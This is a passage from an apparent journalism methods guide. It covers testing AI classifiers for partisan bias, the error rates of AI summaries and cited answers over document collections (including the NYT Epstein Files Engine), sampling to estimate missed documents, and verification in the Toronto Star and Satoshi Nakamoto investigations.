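Suppose a newsroom has a model label 500 statements twice, once under each party's name. The model flags 30 statements only when they carry Party B's name and eight only when they carry Party A's, and it gives the other 462 the same label both times. If the name made no difference, the 38 changes would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to eight would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Party B's name therefore adds a net 22 flags per 500 statements, or 4.4 percentage points, which is enough to make most comparisons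 between the parties unreliable.

Each version should go to the model in a separate request. In an early audit, Loi presented the same argument under one name after another in a single conversation, and could not tell whether the scores changed because of the source or because of the earlier exchanges. The later study used separate requests. The newsroom should also run one version twice under the same name to learn how many labels change even when the input is identical. Because the effect of a name can depend on the message, the sample should include statements typical of each party and some that are not.

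Some swaps produce absurd statements, such as an opposition leader defending the government's budget. A model may label these oddly because they are absurd, so it is worth reporting the result with and without them.

A model can pass this test and still be biased against one party, because swapping party names detects only errors caused by the names. The classifiers in the incivility and TikTok studies never received the party's name, so the test could not have revealed the errors that came from wording or subject matter.

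### Measuring the errors for each party

The most useful test is to draw a separate random sample of each party's statements, have people label them, and calculate the model's recall and false-alarm rate for each party. This detects differences in error rates between parties, whatever the cause. High overall agreement with human coders is not enough, because it can hide a large difference between parties.

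This takes more labelling than most newsrooms expect. Two hundred statements outside the category from each party are barely enough to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 2 percent from one of 6 percent, because the margin of error on that 4-point difference is 3.8 points. With 500 from each party, the margin is about 2.4 points. If the category makes up a tenth of all statements, finding 500 outside it requires labelling about 550 per party. Measuring recall equally well would, as before, take many more.

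Once the newsroom has separate rates for each party, it can apply the correction formula to each. In the two-party example, this restores both shares to 10 percent. Using the average false-alarm rate of 4 percent for both would instead change 9.8 and 13.4 percent to 7.6 and 12.4 percent, widening the false gap between them. A newsroom that cannot collect a separate sample for each party should not use a pooled correction to compare them.

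The same goes for comparing a governor's posts from two different years, if the posts were mostly about schools in the first year and mostly about the border in the second.

### Choosing the human coders

All of these measurements depend on the human labels being fair. Party names influenced Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's coders, so the people who label the evaluation set should not see names whenever the category allows it. Otherwise a model that shares their bias will look accurate for both parties.

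Coders' own politics can also affect their labels. Hakimi and colleagues did not ask about their six coders' politics, which they list as a limitation. In the main round, one coder labelled 37 percent of comments as hostile to immigrants, while three others labelled 16 or 17 percent. That coder's rate was 40 percentage points above the others' on comments about welfare and economic competition, but about the same on comments cheering for the AfD. Such a coder would change the measured error more for some parties than for others.

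A newsroom can check for political bias in its labels by recruiting coders who support different parties and having them all label the same statements. It should then calculate the gap between the parties separately for each coder, before combining the labels by majority vote. If conservative and progressive coders both find that Party B uses more of the rhetoric being measured, their politics cannot explain the result. If only the progressive coders find it, the result of the majority vote will depend on how many coders of each kind the newsroom hired.

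Journalists may not want to tell their employer how they vote, and the staff of one newsroom may have similar politics. Outside coders can solve both problems. Even two, one from each political side, could label a few hundred statements in several days and would probably catch the most damaging mistakes, such as a codebook that classifies one side's favourite insult as ordinary criticism.

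## Summaries and answers drawn from document collections

When a model labels documents in a spreadsheet, each document has its own row, and a reporter can see how the model labeled it. But reporters often want a prose answer to a single question about a whole collection, such as what it contains about a certain banker. That answer has to leave out nearly everything in the collection, and it will read just as smoothly if it omits something important.

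### From a question to a cited answer

Most tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software finds the passages that best match the reporter's question, usually by semantic search, and adds perhaps 20 of them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer from those passages and cites them.

Some models can read a few hundred documents at once, without retrieval. For millions of pages, a model can instead write a database query. For example, it can turn "What did the banker send in 2015?" into a query for every email with that sender and year. The query returns every record that meets its conditions, not just the 20 best matches, but it will miss any email the banker sent from a second address. An agent, a model that carries out several steps by itself, can search repeatedly and use each result to decide what to look for next.

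A model that answers questions from a document collection can miss a relevant document or misreport its contents. Suppose a reporter asks whether a mayor discussed a project with its developer, Rita Kessler, before a vote. One email from a lobbyist reads, "Lunch with RK today. She says the mayor is on board." The search may not retrieve this email, because Kessler's name isn't in it. If it does, the model may not connect "RK" with Kessler. If the model does, it may write that the mayor supported the project, although the email only records what Kessler said. It may also cite the wrong email. The reporter can catch the last two mistakes by opening the cited document, but if the answer leaves out the email, there is no citation to check.

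AI tools can miss many relevant documents when they search. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to search the web for 102 articles that used the term "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern. The articles had already been identified in a published review. The best tool found 42, and all five together named only 57.

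Lack of access caused much of the shortfall. When the researchers signed two of the tools in to a university library, OpenAI's Codex went from finding 42 articles to 82, and Anthropic's Claude Code from 15 to 79. Even then, Claude Code found 93 percent of the articles published since 2020 but only 39 percent of those from before 2000. One journal's older articles exist online only as scanned images, which can't be searched as text. A newsroom's own collection has no paywalls, but it may well have pages with missing or garbled text. A reporter can estimate how many relevant documents a search missed by checking a sample of the documents it didn't return.

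### The TikTok test and the loss of attribution

A tool can also make errors when it has the right documents. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos collected 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, nearly all of them news articles and legal documents. They put five questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads and cites the passages. The questions ranged from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to a narrow one for the arguments in a single Supreme Court case, point by point and with page numbers. The researchers repeated the questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100.

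Thirty percent of the responses contained at least one statement that the documents did not support. The rate was 13 percent for NotebookLM and 40 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini. A faulty response usually contained more than one such statement. The researchers rated half of these statements "moderate", meaning false but plausible, and another 14 percent "alarming". In one alarming case, ChatGPT described a ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that was not in the document it cited.

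Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's citations for its lower rate and conclude that the choice of tool matters more than the prompt. The evidence for this is thin because the test had only 40 responses, one person judged them all, and a gap of this size between NotebookLM and the other two tools could be chance. The tools also used different underlying models, so the test could not isolate the effect of citations. The companies have since replaced the 2025 models, so the percentages are out of date.

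The tools invented a few quotations but rarely made up names or numbers. Most of their errors were overinterpretation. For example, a tool would state that a filing was "intended for legal practitioners" when nothing in the filing supported this. In other cases, a tool dropped the attribution and presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as a fact about TikTok's dangers. Hedges such as "is seen as" didn't help, because they left out who held the view.

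Omitting attribution is especially dangerous when summarising court files, which consist largely of one side's claims. Suppose a lawsuit alleges that a contractor bribed building inspectors, and a model summarises this as "The contractor bribed inspectors", citing page 12 of the complaint. The reporter opens page 12 and finds the bribery described in detail, so the citation seems to support the summary. The reporter will notice the problem only by asking who is making the claim.

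One remedy is to have the model fill in a spreadsheet with separate columns for the claim, the speaker, the exact words and the page before it writes any prose. An empty speaker cell is much easier to notice than a missing "according to". Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* describes a session in which the journalist Aaron Brezel recommended spreadsheets over chatbots for investigations because they keep the sources and each step of the work visible.

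### Tests of newer tools

In *FieldGuide*, Hagar (2026) gave GPT-5.5 five tasks on 38 records from the Chicago Police Department. The model did each task three times, once with the original files, once with a retrieval system and once with a map of the collection's topics. Hagar found nine errors in the 15 responses, none of them severe, and no invented sources. The result is encouraging, but the tasks differ too much from the TikTok questions for a comparison to measure progress.

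Some of the errors would still matter in a story. Working from the original files, the model treated a partial figure for ammunition purchases as representative of the total and greatly understated the number of rounds. With the topic map, it omitted the names of an officer and the officer's partner from its account of a use-of-force report, although the task asked for the key people. Hagar classed these omissions as minor because the account was otherwise correct, but a reporter covering police violence would probably disagree.

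Hagar also asked the model for story leads, which three people rated without knowing how the model had produced them. On a five-point scale for quality, leads from the original files averaged 3.6, those from the topic map 2.7 and those from the retrieval system 2.4. This is weak evidence, because there were only five leads of each kind and the raters agreed poorly. But it makes sense that a model would find fewer surprises if it sees only the passages that match its searches.

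In another part of their study, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM. All three tools identified the 18 articles that discussed the Spanish plume at length. But of the 84 articles that mentioned it only in passing, they classed between 40 and 79 percent as substantial discussion. A similar error in an investigation would present a name on a guest list as evidence of a relationship.

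Quotations were more reliable, though not from every tool. The researchers asked each tool for one supporting quotation per article and used a program to look for it in the text. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code matched word for word. NotebookLM altered seven of its 101, and more than half of those it copied correctly had the wrong page number. In a longer summary, NotebookLM attributed to one article a sentence from a referee's comments on the manuscript. A web search for that sentence would still have found a match.

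The summaries also overstated agreement. The prompt instructed the tools not to claim a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one, yet one summary claimed "absolute consensus". Another described the plume as moist, although the original definition calls it dry. Several of the articles contain the same mistake, so a citation to them would have been valid. Similarly, in a document leak, a rumour that five people forwarded could look like five confirmations.

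A newsroom can test its own system by keeping a list of questions with known answers. La Silla Vacía, a Colombian news site, did this for a chatbot that answers questions from its archive, according to GIJN's *What We Learned Building a Chatbot for La Silla Vacía’s Newsroom Archive*. The newsroom reran the whole list whenever it changed the prompt, the model or a setting. For an investigation, the list should include some questions whose answers aren't in the documents, to check whether the model's response acknowledges that.

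### Why a valid citation doesn't prove the sentence

A citation can link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports from the web and checked their citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the model.

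These rates may be too low. The researchers, who work for the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, used a model as the judge and counted uncertain cases as failures. They also assumed that each citation covered all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, which may not always be right. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions an earlier benchmark in which citations were accurate 78 to 94 percent of the time. Even at the best of these rates, about one citation in 16 fails.

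A reporter should not assume that a report is more reliable because the tool consulted more sources. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The judge's strictness does not explain the decline, because the same judge scored the reports at both limits.

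Models can also give the right answer but point to the wrong evidence. On *CiteVQA* (2026), which tests models on questions about documents, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score for getting both the answer and its location right, at 76.0. It found 68.9 percent of the evidence when all of it was in one document, but only 55.3 percent when it was spread over several.

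van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to see how it decides whether to add a citation. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal calculations from one run into the other to see which parts changed its tendency to cite. The decision relied heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. The model could therefore recall an answer from its training and attach a citation to a document that happened to mention the same name.

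This finding comes from one small model answering one-fact questions, and larger models may work differently. If the cited page supports a sentence, a reporter can rely on the page regardless of how the model arrived at the sentence. But until someone reads the page, the citation may show little more than that the page mentions the right person.

Software can help with part of the checking. At the summit that Consumer Reports attended, Dylan Freedman and James O'Toole of The New York Times described building tools that prevent unsupported claims from appearing on screen as if they were verified. Such a tool can block a quotation that isn't in the cited document, but, as with ProPublica's science grants, finding the words doesn't prove that the model interpreted them correctly.

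### Small models and the problem of merging

Reporters sometimes can't send confidential documents to an outside company. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert, 2025) therefore tested three small models on a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory. It used 64 documents about AI's effect on the environment and 292 about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeenshire, Scotland. The model summarised the collection, planned several lines of research, wrote a report with citations on each, scored the reports and merged those that passed into a final brief. A run took two to three hours.

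The table gives the results for the separate reports. The severity score is the average number of points per report, with one point for each minor unsupported claim, two for each major one and three for each critical one.

| Model | Collection | Claims supported | Severity score | Invalid citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | AI and environment | 95% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | AI and environment | 100% | 8.6 | 10% |
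| GPT-OSS 20B | AI and environment | 92% | 22.5 | 0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | Trump golf course | 98% | 1.0 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Trump golf course | 100% | 1.5 | 0% |

Gemma ran out of memory on the golf course documents. Qwen did well on both collections, which shows that a newsroom can get useful results without sending its files anywhere.

GPT-OSS had no invalid citations on either collection, but its severity score was 15 times as high on the environmental documents. It often referred to facts and documents that it had not found in its searches. The researchers suggest that it was drawing on its training data, which probably covered AI's environmental impact far better than Scottish planning permits. If they are right, a reporter would need to be most careful with collections about famous people and events, because the model has already learned more about them that it could mix into its answers.

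In the golf course collection, the models concentrated on the main subjects, building plans and permits, and overlooked other material that might have been valuable. This is a weakness in investigations, because the interesting document often has little to do with the rest.

The system could not correct earlier errors when it merged the reports, so every mistake carried over into the final brief. While merging its reports on the golf course documents, Qwen also added two severe unsupported claims and an invalid citation, although the separate reports had been good.

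Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, found the same weakness in three larger research systems. They sampled sentences from each step and counted a mistake if the step's input didn't support the sentence or if a needed citation was missing. In two of the systems, a model summarised one document at a time and made mistakes in 0.9 and 14.9 percent of sentences. In the third, Nvidia's AI-Q, a model summarised all the results of a search together and made mistakes in 62 percent. The systems used different models, which may explain part of the gap. An automatic judge scored the sentences and matched human verdicts only 76 percent of the time, but a gap this wide probably reflects a real difference.

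About 85 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports arose in the step that assembled the reports. Roughly a third of that step's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes. A reporter can avoid much of this by asking for a separate summary of each document and combining the summaries by hand. This means more reading, but the reporter will know which document each fact came from.

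### Summaries of public meetings

Local newsrooms use models to follow meetings they can't staff. The newspaper group Hearst built Assembly, a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings of city councils, school boards and legislatures, according to INMA's *Hearst’s new tool harnesses AI to expand local news coverage*. A summary can leave out the item a reporter needed even when the transcript is perfect.

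A team led by the journalist Hilke Schellmann had four chatbots summarise local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York, running each prompt five times (*I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism*, CJR, 2025). Every chatbot except Gemini 2.5 Pro produced better summaries of about 200 words than humans did, with more facts and almost nothing invented. The chatbots' summaries of about 500 words contained only about half the facts in the human versions, and more inventions. Each human summary took three to four hours to write, and each chatbot summary took about a minute.

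The drop partly reflects how the team scored the long summaries. A person had chosen which facts belonged in the human version, so a chatbot summary with different facts, perhaps equally good ones, would score badly. Even so, a reporter who reads only the summary is relying on the chatbot's selection of facts. CJR recommends using long summaries only for background.

*Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared a model's list of issues from seven California council meetings with a list made by research assistants. The model's list matched 102 of the assistants' 133 issues, or 77 percent. Of the 31 it missed, 14 came from one meeting in Compton, where the model had merged or left out several procedural items, including requests for closed sessions. These omissions hardly mattered to the researchers, who were studying policy debates, but they would matter to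 a reporter investigating what a council discusses in private.

Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, compared three OpenAI models on 114 meetings and found accuracy problems concentrated in White House press briefings, possibly because reporters' questions often contain claims that the spokesperson disputes, which makes it easy to attribute a claim to the wrong side. The researchers work for Cisco, which sells meeting software, and models wrote most of the reference summaries and did the scoring. The difference between types of meeting is therefore more informative than the scores.

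### The Epstein Files Engine

On January 30, 2026, the US Justice Department released its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in prison while facing sex-trafficking charges. The Times counted about three million PDF pages, 1.1 million emails, 200,000 images and over 1,000 recordings. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent the newspaper built to search them. A prototype answered its first question two days after the release, and reporters could use the finished tool from February 9.

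The Engine turns a reporter's question into database queries over three collections. The first holds the new files and earlier Epstein releases, including captions that a model wrote for images in the PDFs. The second is the newspaper's archive, and the third is a feed of other outlets' headlines about Epstein. A reporter could type just a name, and the Engine would look for pages that mentioned it, check what the Times and others had already published, and combine the results in a report with citations and a section on existing coverage.

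The paper's example queries search for a name and a variant of it as literal text, so they would miss a person whom an email calls by initials or by a nickname the model hadn't included. One of the biggest stories from the files began with such an email. According to the Reuters Institute, a BBC listener searching for initials, shortened names and places found the message behind the report that the former Prince Andrew appeared to have shared confidential documents with Epstein. The check on other outlets covers only headlines, so a fact reported deep in another outlet's story could look new.

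Between the launch and mid-June, more than 100 journalists asked the Engine 4,500 questions. They asked for profiles of individuals, unreported payments, timelines of contact between two people, and possible coded language. One used it to compare writing styles in search of the author of an anonymous document. About 60 of the resulting reports were targeted investigations of this kind, and at least 20 of those contributed to published stories on subjects from finance and politics to Epstein's childhood.

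These figures show that the Engine was useful, but they don't measure its accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues don't give an error rate for its answers. They do report that many of the questions that led to no story concerned living people and unproven allegations, and that most leads did not pass the newspaper's verification.

The Times warned reporters not to trust the Engine's statistical claims, in addition to its usual rule that they must check every finding against the original documents. A database counts accurately, but it counts only what the query specifies. If a reporter asks how often a banker met Epstein, the query might count the pages that contain both names. One dinner could then count five times, because each reply in an email thread repeats the original message, and a meeting would not count at all if the email calls the banker "J."

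Models can also get arithmetic wrong. According to Consumer Reports, American City Business Journals at first let a model do the calculations in its work with public records, and the model made up numbers. The publisher now uses ordinary code for arithmetic and a model only for jobs that tolerate some imprecision. A reporter who wants a number from a tool like the Engine should read the query and then open a sample of the records it counted.

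### What the duplicate detector could hide

The release contained many pages more than once, often with new reference numbers or as a slightly different scan. To help reporters find new material, the Times built a detector called Diff that compares pages by both text and appearance. An embedding of 384 numbers represents the text. For appearance, Diff shrinks the page to a tiny grid and records whether neighbouring cells get lighter or darker, which gives 64 more values. The similarity score for two pages that have both kinds of information is

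s = (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) / 3

where each similarity is 1 for a perfect match. The added 1 prevents blank pages from breaking the calculation. Diff flagged a page as a duplicate if its score with another page was at least 0.92, which means that the two similarities had to add up to at least 1.76.

Pages that are not copies can easily pass this test. For example, two monthly statements from the same bank look almost identical and share most of their wording. If their visual similarity is 0.95 and text similarity is 0.85, the score is 0.93, and Diff treats them as duplicates even though every transaction is different.

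Nguyen and colleagues later checked Diff on 400 pages, each paired with its closest match. One person labelled the pairs. The table shows the results for the cut-off the Times used and two alternatives, adjusted to represent all 2.7 million pages in the check.

| Cut-off | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 64% | 26% |
| 0.92 (used) | 28% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 8% | 100% |

At the cut-off of 0.92, Diff caught 86 percent of the exact copies, but only 28 percent of the pages it flagged were exact copies. It flagged about 630,000 pages, so roughly 450,000 pages, or one in six in the collection, were flagged but were not exact copies. The example query for a person's name leaves out flagged pages, so a reporter who relied on it could have missed any of these. The number left out may be smaller if the system kept one page from each pair, and many of the pages were probably routine forms.

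The most serious loss would be a page that the Justice Department released twice with different redactions. Suppose a name is blacked out in one version and visible in the other. A search for the name cannot match the first version, and if Diff has flagged the second as a duplicate, the query drops it, so the Engine would not return a page that names the person. The researchers call such pairs the most useful near-duplicates and the easiest to miss, because their scores fall close to the cut-off.

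The Times set the duplicate filter's cut-off by hand during the first rush of reporting, in response to reporters' comments, and chose to remove as many repeats as possible. That was reasonable for finding something new quickly, but it is the wrong setting for establishing that a person does not appear in the files. To establish that, the reporter should run the query again without the filter and compare the different versions of any page that matters.

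## Checking a claim before naming a person

Flags, counts and cited answers can all lead a reporter to a name, but none of them is enough to accuse anyone. Jonathan Stray objects to accusing people on the strength of a model that is right 95 percent of the time, and a hypothetical list shows the risk. If a newsroom has the names of 20 doctors, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of belonging on the list, then on average one of the 20 is innocent, and the chance that the whole list is right is only 36 percent. Real lists can be much worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 disciplinary orders, the model was 96 percent accurate, but two-thirds of its flags were wrong.

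### From a flag to an accusation

Suppose a model flags a medical board's order about a fictional Dr. Ellen Marsh, citing the sentence "Respondent had sexual contact with Patient A." The reporter first has to read the whole order, because the sentence may come from a summary of the complaint, which the board may have found unproved ten pages later. The reporter should also copy the date, outcome and licence number from the order itself, not from the model's spreadsheet. The Times's reporters did a similar check when they went back to the election recordings before quoting them.

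Kessler (2026) warns in *We're Putting Our Reputations on the Line* that a sworn deposition can contain a lie, a government report can mislead and an email can be taken out of context. Kessler, a former Washington Post fact-checker, helped start a publication that uses AI to search large document collections and links its stories to the evidence.

Before naming Marsh, the reporter needs to look for an appeal, a later order and any other doctor with the same name. Searching by name and licence number is safer than relying on the model's flags. An order clearing Marsh might read only "The order of 3 May is vacated", with no mention of sexual misconduct for the model to flag.

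The next step is to find evidence that doesn't come from the same complaint, such as a court record or an interview with a former colleague. A news story that quotes the board's order adds no independent evidence. Many leads fail at this step, as most of the Times's Epstein leads did.

The reporter then asks Marsh to reply to a specific allegation, with a date and a document, and allows enough time to find the records. Marsh can't answer "our software flagged you". If Marsh produces a ruling that overturned the order, the reporter has to check the ruling and find out why the earlier search missed it. If the accusation is a count, such as the number of times a senator has insulted judges, the senator needs to see the definition and the list of posts to do more than deny the total.

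### How well people catch a model's mistakes

These steps work only if the reviewer notices when the model is wrong. In the example of 1,000 orders, the model flagged 16 correctly and 33 wrongly. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of the wrong flags will miss about three, so about three of the 19 doctors the newsroom names will be innocent. If the reviewer catches only half, the newsroom will name about as many innocent doctors as guilty ones.

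People tend to go along with a model's suggestion, as annotators did in the studies described earlier. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) provides more direct evidence about wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 percent and about 45 percent. A mammogram is harder to interpret than a plain sentence in a disciplinary order, so reporters may do better on clear cases. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a flag is correct because an expert approved it.

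A newsroom can make reviewers less likely to approve flags without checking them by mixing the flagged orders with unflagged ones and hiding the model's labels and explanations. The reviewer then has to decide what each order shows. The newsroom can also measure how well its reviewers do by falsely flagging 20 orders it knows are irrelevant. If a reviewer approves four of them, the catch rate is about 80 percent, although 20 orders give only a rough estimate. Before publication, a second person should read the evidence against each named person and try to show that the accusation is wrong.

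### Sampling the documents the model did not flag

Reading every flagged document removes only the false alarms. To estimate how many relevant documents the model missed, somebody has to read a random sample of the unflagged documents.

Suppose the pile has 100,000 documents, and a reporter reads 300 and finds nothing relevant. If a share p of the pile is relevant, the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant documents is

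(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which is 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. Even if the pile contains 1,000 relevant documents, one sample in 20 will contain none of them. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: after n random items with no hits, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n.

| Random documents read, none relevant | Share that could still be relevant | Documents missed in a pile of 100,000 |
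|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | up to 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | up to 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 100 |

These limits can be large compared with the number of cases the newsroom has found. If reporters have confirmed 400 cases among the flagged documents, and a sample of 300 unflagged documents contains no relevant ones, the model may have found every case or only 400 of 1,400, a recall of 29 percent. If the sample contains two relevant documents, the best estimate is that the unflagged pile holds about 670, but the true number could be from about 80 to 2,400.

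Reading the documents the model came closest to flagging is worth doing because it finds missed documents faster, but it doesn't replace the random sample. If 5,000 of the 100,000 documents were near misses, and a reporter reads 300 of those at random and finds none relevant, then probably no more than about 50 of the near misses are relevant. The reporter still doesn't know how many of the other 95,000 documents are relevant.

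A newsroom can also check how many cases it already knows about are flagged by the model, provided it didn't use them to write the prompt. The Atlanta reporters, for example, began with about 70 cases in Georgia. If a model flagged all 70, it could still miss up to about 4 percent of similar cases, by the rule of three. It may miss more in states whose regulators describe misconduct in vaguer language.

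A second search by a different method can also help estimate how many documents the model missed. Suppose the model finds 400 relevant documents, a keyword search finds 300, and 240 appear in both lists. The model has found 80 percent of what the keyword search found. If it also found 80 percent of all the relevant documents, the collection contains 400 / 0.8, or 500, of them. This assumes that the two methods miss documents independently. In practice both are likely to miss the same garbled scans and euphemisms, which makes the estimate too low.

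How much of this work a story needs depends on its claim. An accusation against one doctor is unaffected if the model missed 1,000 others, as long as none of the missed documents clears that doctor. A total needs an estimate of how many cases the model missed, unless the newsroom reports it as a minimum. A comparison between two states or two parties needs a separate sample from each. A claim that there is "no evidence of" something needs the most checking. Finding no other payments in a sample of 300 documents cannot support the sentence "The files contain no other payment to the senator", because one missed payment would make it false.

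### The Toronto Star's count of mayors' decisions

The Toronto Star used AI to help examine over 4,000 decisions by local governments. Newsroom America's *Toronto Star Used AI to Analyse 4,000 Municipal Decisions* (2026) reports that the Star's journalists stayed in charge of the work, but gives no details of the checks. HR Reporter's *Ontario's strong-mayor powers used predominantly for hiring and firing* describes a Star investigation of more than 4,200 decisions. It doesn't mention AI, but the subject and numbers match so closely that this is very probably the same project.

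Since 2023 Ontario has let some mayors make decisions that used to require a council majority, such as hiring and firing senior staff. The province justified these "strong-mayor" powers as a way to reach its goal of building 1.5 million homes by the end of 2031. The Star found that only 2 percent of the decisions made with them were directly tied to housing, and that the most common use was for staffing and other organisational changes. Mayors must document each use of the powers in writing by the next business day and make the document public, so the Star had an unusually complete record if the mayors complied.

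False alarms could not undermine the finding on housing, because removing them would make the 2 percent even smaller. Misses could, but for the true share to be 10 percent, the analysis would have had to miss four out of five housing decisions. Reading 300 random decisions from those not classified as housing would be enough to check this. If none concerned housing, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about 40 missed decisions. Added to the 84 already found among the 4,200, they would bring the share to no more than 3 percent.

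The definition matters more than the model's errors here. A mayor who hires a planning chief to approve more homes has made a staffing decision, but could reasonably say it was also about housing. If the Star counted only decisions "directly" tied to housing, it would have excluded many decisions like this. A second label for staffing decisions with a stated housing purpose would show how much the result depends on the definition.

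The Star's claims about individual mayors needed ordinary reporting. It reported at least nine cases in which a mayor had fired a chief administrative officer or another top official. In Orillia, Mayor Don McIsaac dismissed an incoming chief administrative officer, whom the council had approved, days before the official was to start. A reporter could confirm the dismissal from the written decision, but probably not that the official had just collected a new phone and laptop, or that the council later asked the province to take the powers away. McIsaac told the Star that the powers were about accountability and that Orillia had used them well. Readers could compare his answer with the facts, which neither side disputed.

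### The New York Times and Satoshi Nakamoto

In April 2026 The New York Times named Adam Back, a British cryptographer, as the person most likely to have invented the digital currency Bitcoin under the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto. Unlike the Orillia dismissal, which was on record, this identification did not appear in any document.

John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, worked with Dylan Freedman of the paper's AI team to compare Satoshi's writing with posts from 1992 to 2008 on three mailing lists. People interested in cryptography and privacy had used these lists to discuss ideas that led to Bitcoin. The crypto news site Unchained counts 134,308 posts, and BeInCrypto's *NYT May Have Unmasked the Real Satoshi After a 1-Year Probe* puts the number of users at 34,000.

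Stylometry tries to identify who wrote a text from measurable habits, such as how often a writer uses common words. Traditional stylometry had not worked for the investigation, according to Index.vn, a website that summarised the article. Freedman then used AI-based text analysis to filter the posts for British spellings, sentences ending in "also", confusion of "its" and "it's", and certain hyphenation mistakes. This left eight suspects, including Back. The analysis also included a search for technical terms without synonyms, according to the Online News Association. Such terms are useful because another writer could not easily have expressed the same idea in different words.

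Three separate analyses of the writing ranked Back closest to Satoshi. Back shared 67 of Satoshi's 325 distinct hyphenation errors, and the next candidate shared 38, according to Particle.news' *NYT Investigation Names Adam Back as Leading Candidate for Satoshi Nakamoto*. The Times also had evidence beyond style, since Back invented Hashcash, which Satoshi's original Bitcoin paper cites.

According to the Online News Association's entry, the paper "rigorously double-checked" the analysis against the posts. That check can confirm that Back wrote a phrase or made an error, but it can't establish how many other people would match Satoshi equally well.

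Suppose only one writer in 5,000 has a certain combination of habits. Among 34,000 people, about seven would have it by chance. If Satoshi is also on the lists, a person with those habits has only about a one in eight chance of being Satoshi, before any other evidence is considered. If Satoshi never posted there under a real name, every match is wrong, including the one ranked first.

The amount of text also matters. The posts average about four per user, too few to reveal most people's habits. Somebody who posted hundreds of times had far more chances to repeat one of Satoshi's errors, so a fair comparison has to allow for how much each candidate wrote. Bitcoin Institute (2026) notes that one of the three lists was the discussion list for Hashcash. That list would naturally contain a lot of Back's writing and vocabulary. One of the obscure phrases that Back and Satoshi shared, "partial pre-image",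 describes the kind of calculation Hashcash uses, so any author who built on Hashcash might have picked it up.

Three analyses of the same posts are not independent pieces of evidence. If Back's writing is over-represented in the posts, all three may favour him for that reason.

The best test would be to run the method on writers whose identity is known. The newsroom could hide the names on some later writing by 50 list members and count how often the method picks the right person. It should decide which habits to look for before comparing suspects, because a reporter who already suspects someone can easily pick habits that person has. The newsletter writer sergiobtc quotes Carreyrou as recalling that Back's "shifty eyes" and "awkward chuckle" in an HBO documentary first aroused suspicion.

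Carreyrou presented the evidence to Back at a Bitcoin conference in El Salvador. Back denied being Satoshi, both then and after publication, and attributed the similarities to coincidence and the reporter's confirmation bias. He also declined to share the metadata (technical information attached to each message) from his emails. According to Index.vn, the way Back denied the claim made Carreyrou more suspicious. But an innocent person may also be nervous when confronted, and may have private reasons for withholding such data. A reply is a useful check only if the reporter has decided what answer would count against the story.

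Critics objected mainly to the kind of evidence the article offered. Sergiobtc pointed out that it included no private key, no signature from Satoshi's Bitcoin wallet and no corroborating witness. Brave New Coin's *New York Times Names Adam Back as Bitcoin’s Creator* also found the evidence insufficient, and reported scepticism and frustration among people who work with cryptocurrency. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was undecided, writing in *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?* that the article was convincing, "but it's written to be convincing". Fortune (2026) called Back "not a bad guess", but noted that Newsweek in 2014 and an HBO documentary in 2024 had each named a different person as Satoshi.

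Style analysis has a poor record of identifying Satoshi. Studies of Satoshi's "linguistic fingerprint" have reached very different answers, according to *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Some ranked Craig Wright highly, but in 2024 the High Court in London ruled that he was not Satoshi and had forged documents on a large scale. Members of the mailing lists had also discussed software to disguise writing style, so Satoshi may have deliberately written in a different style.

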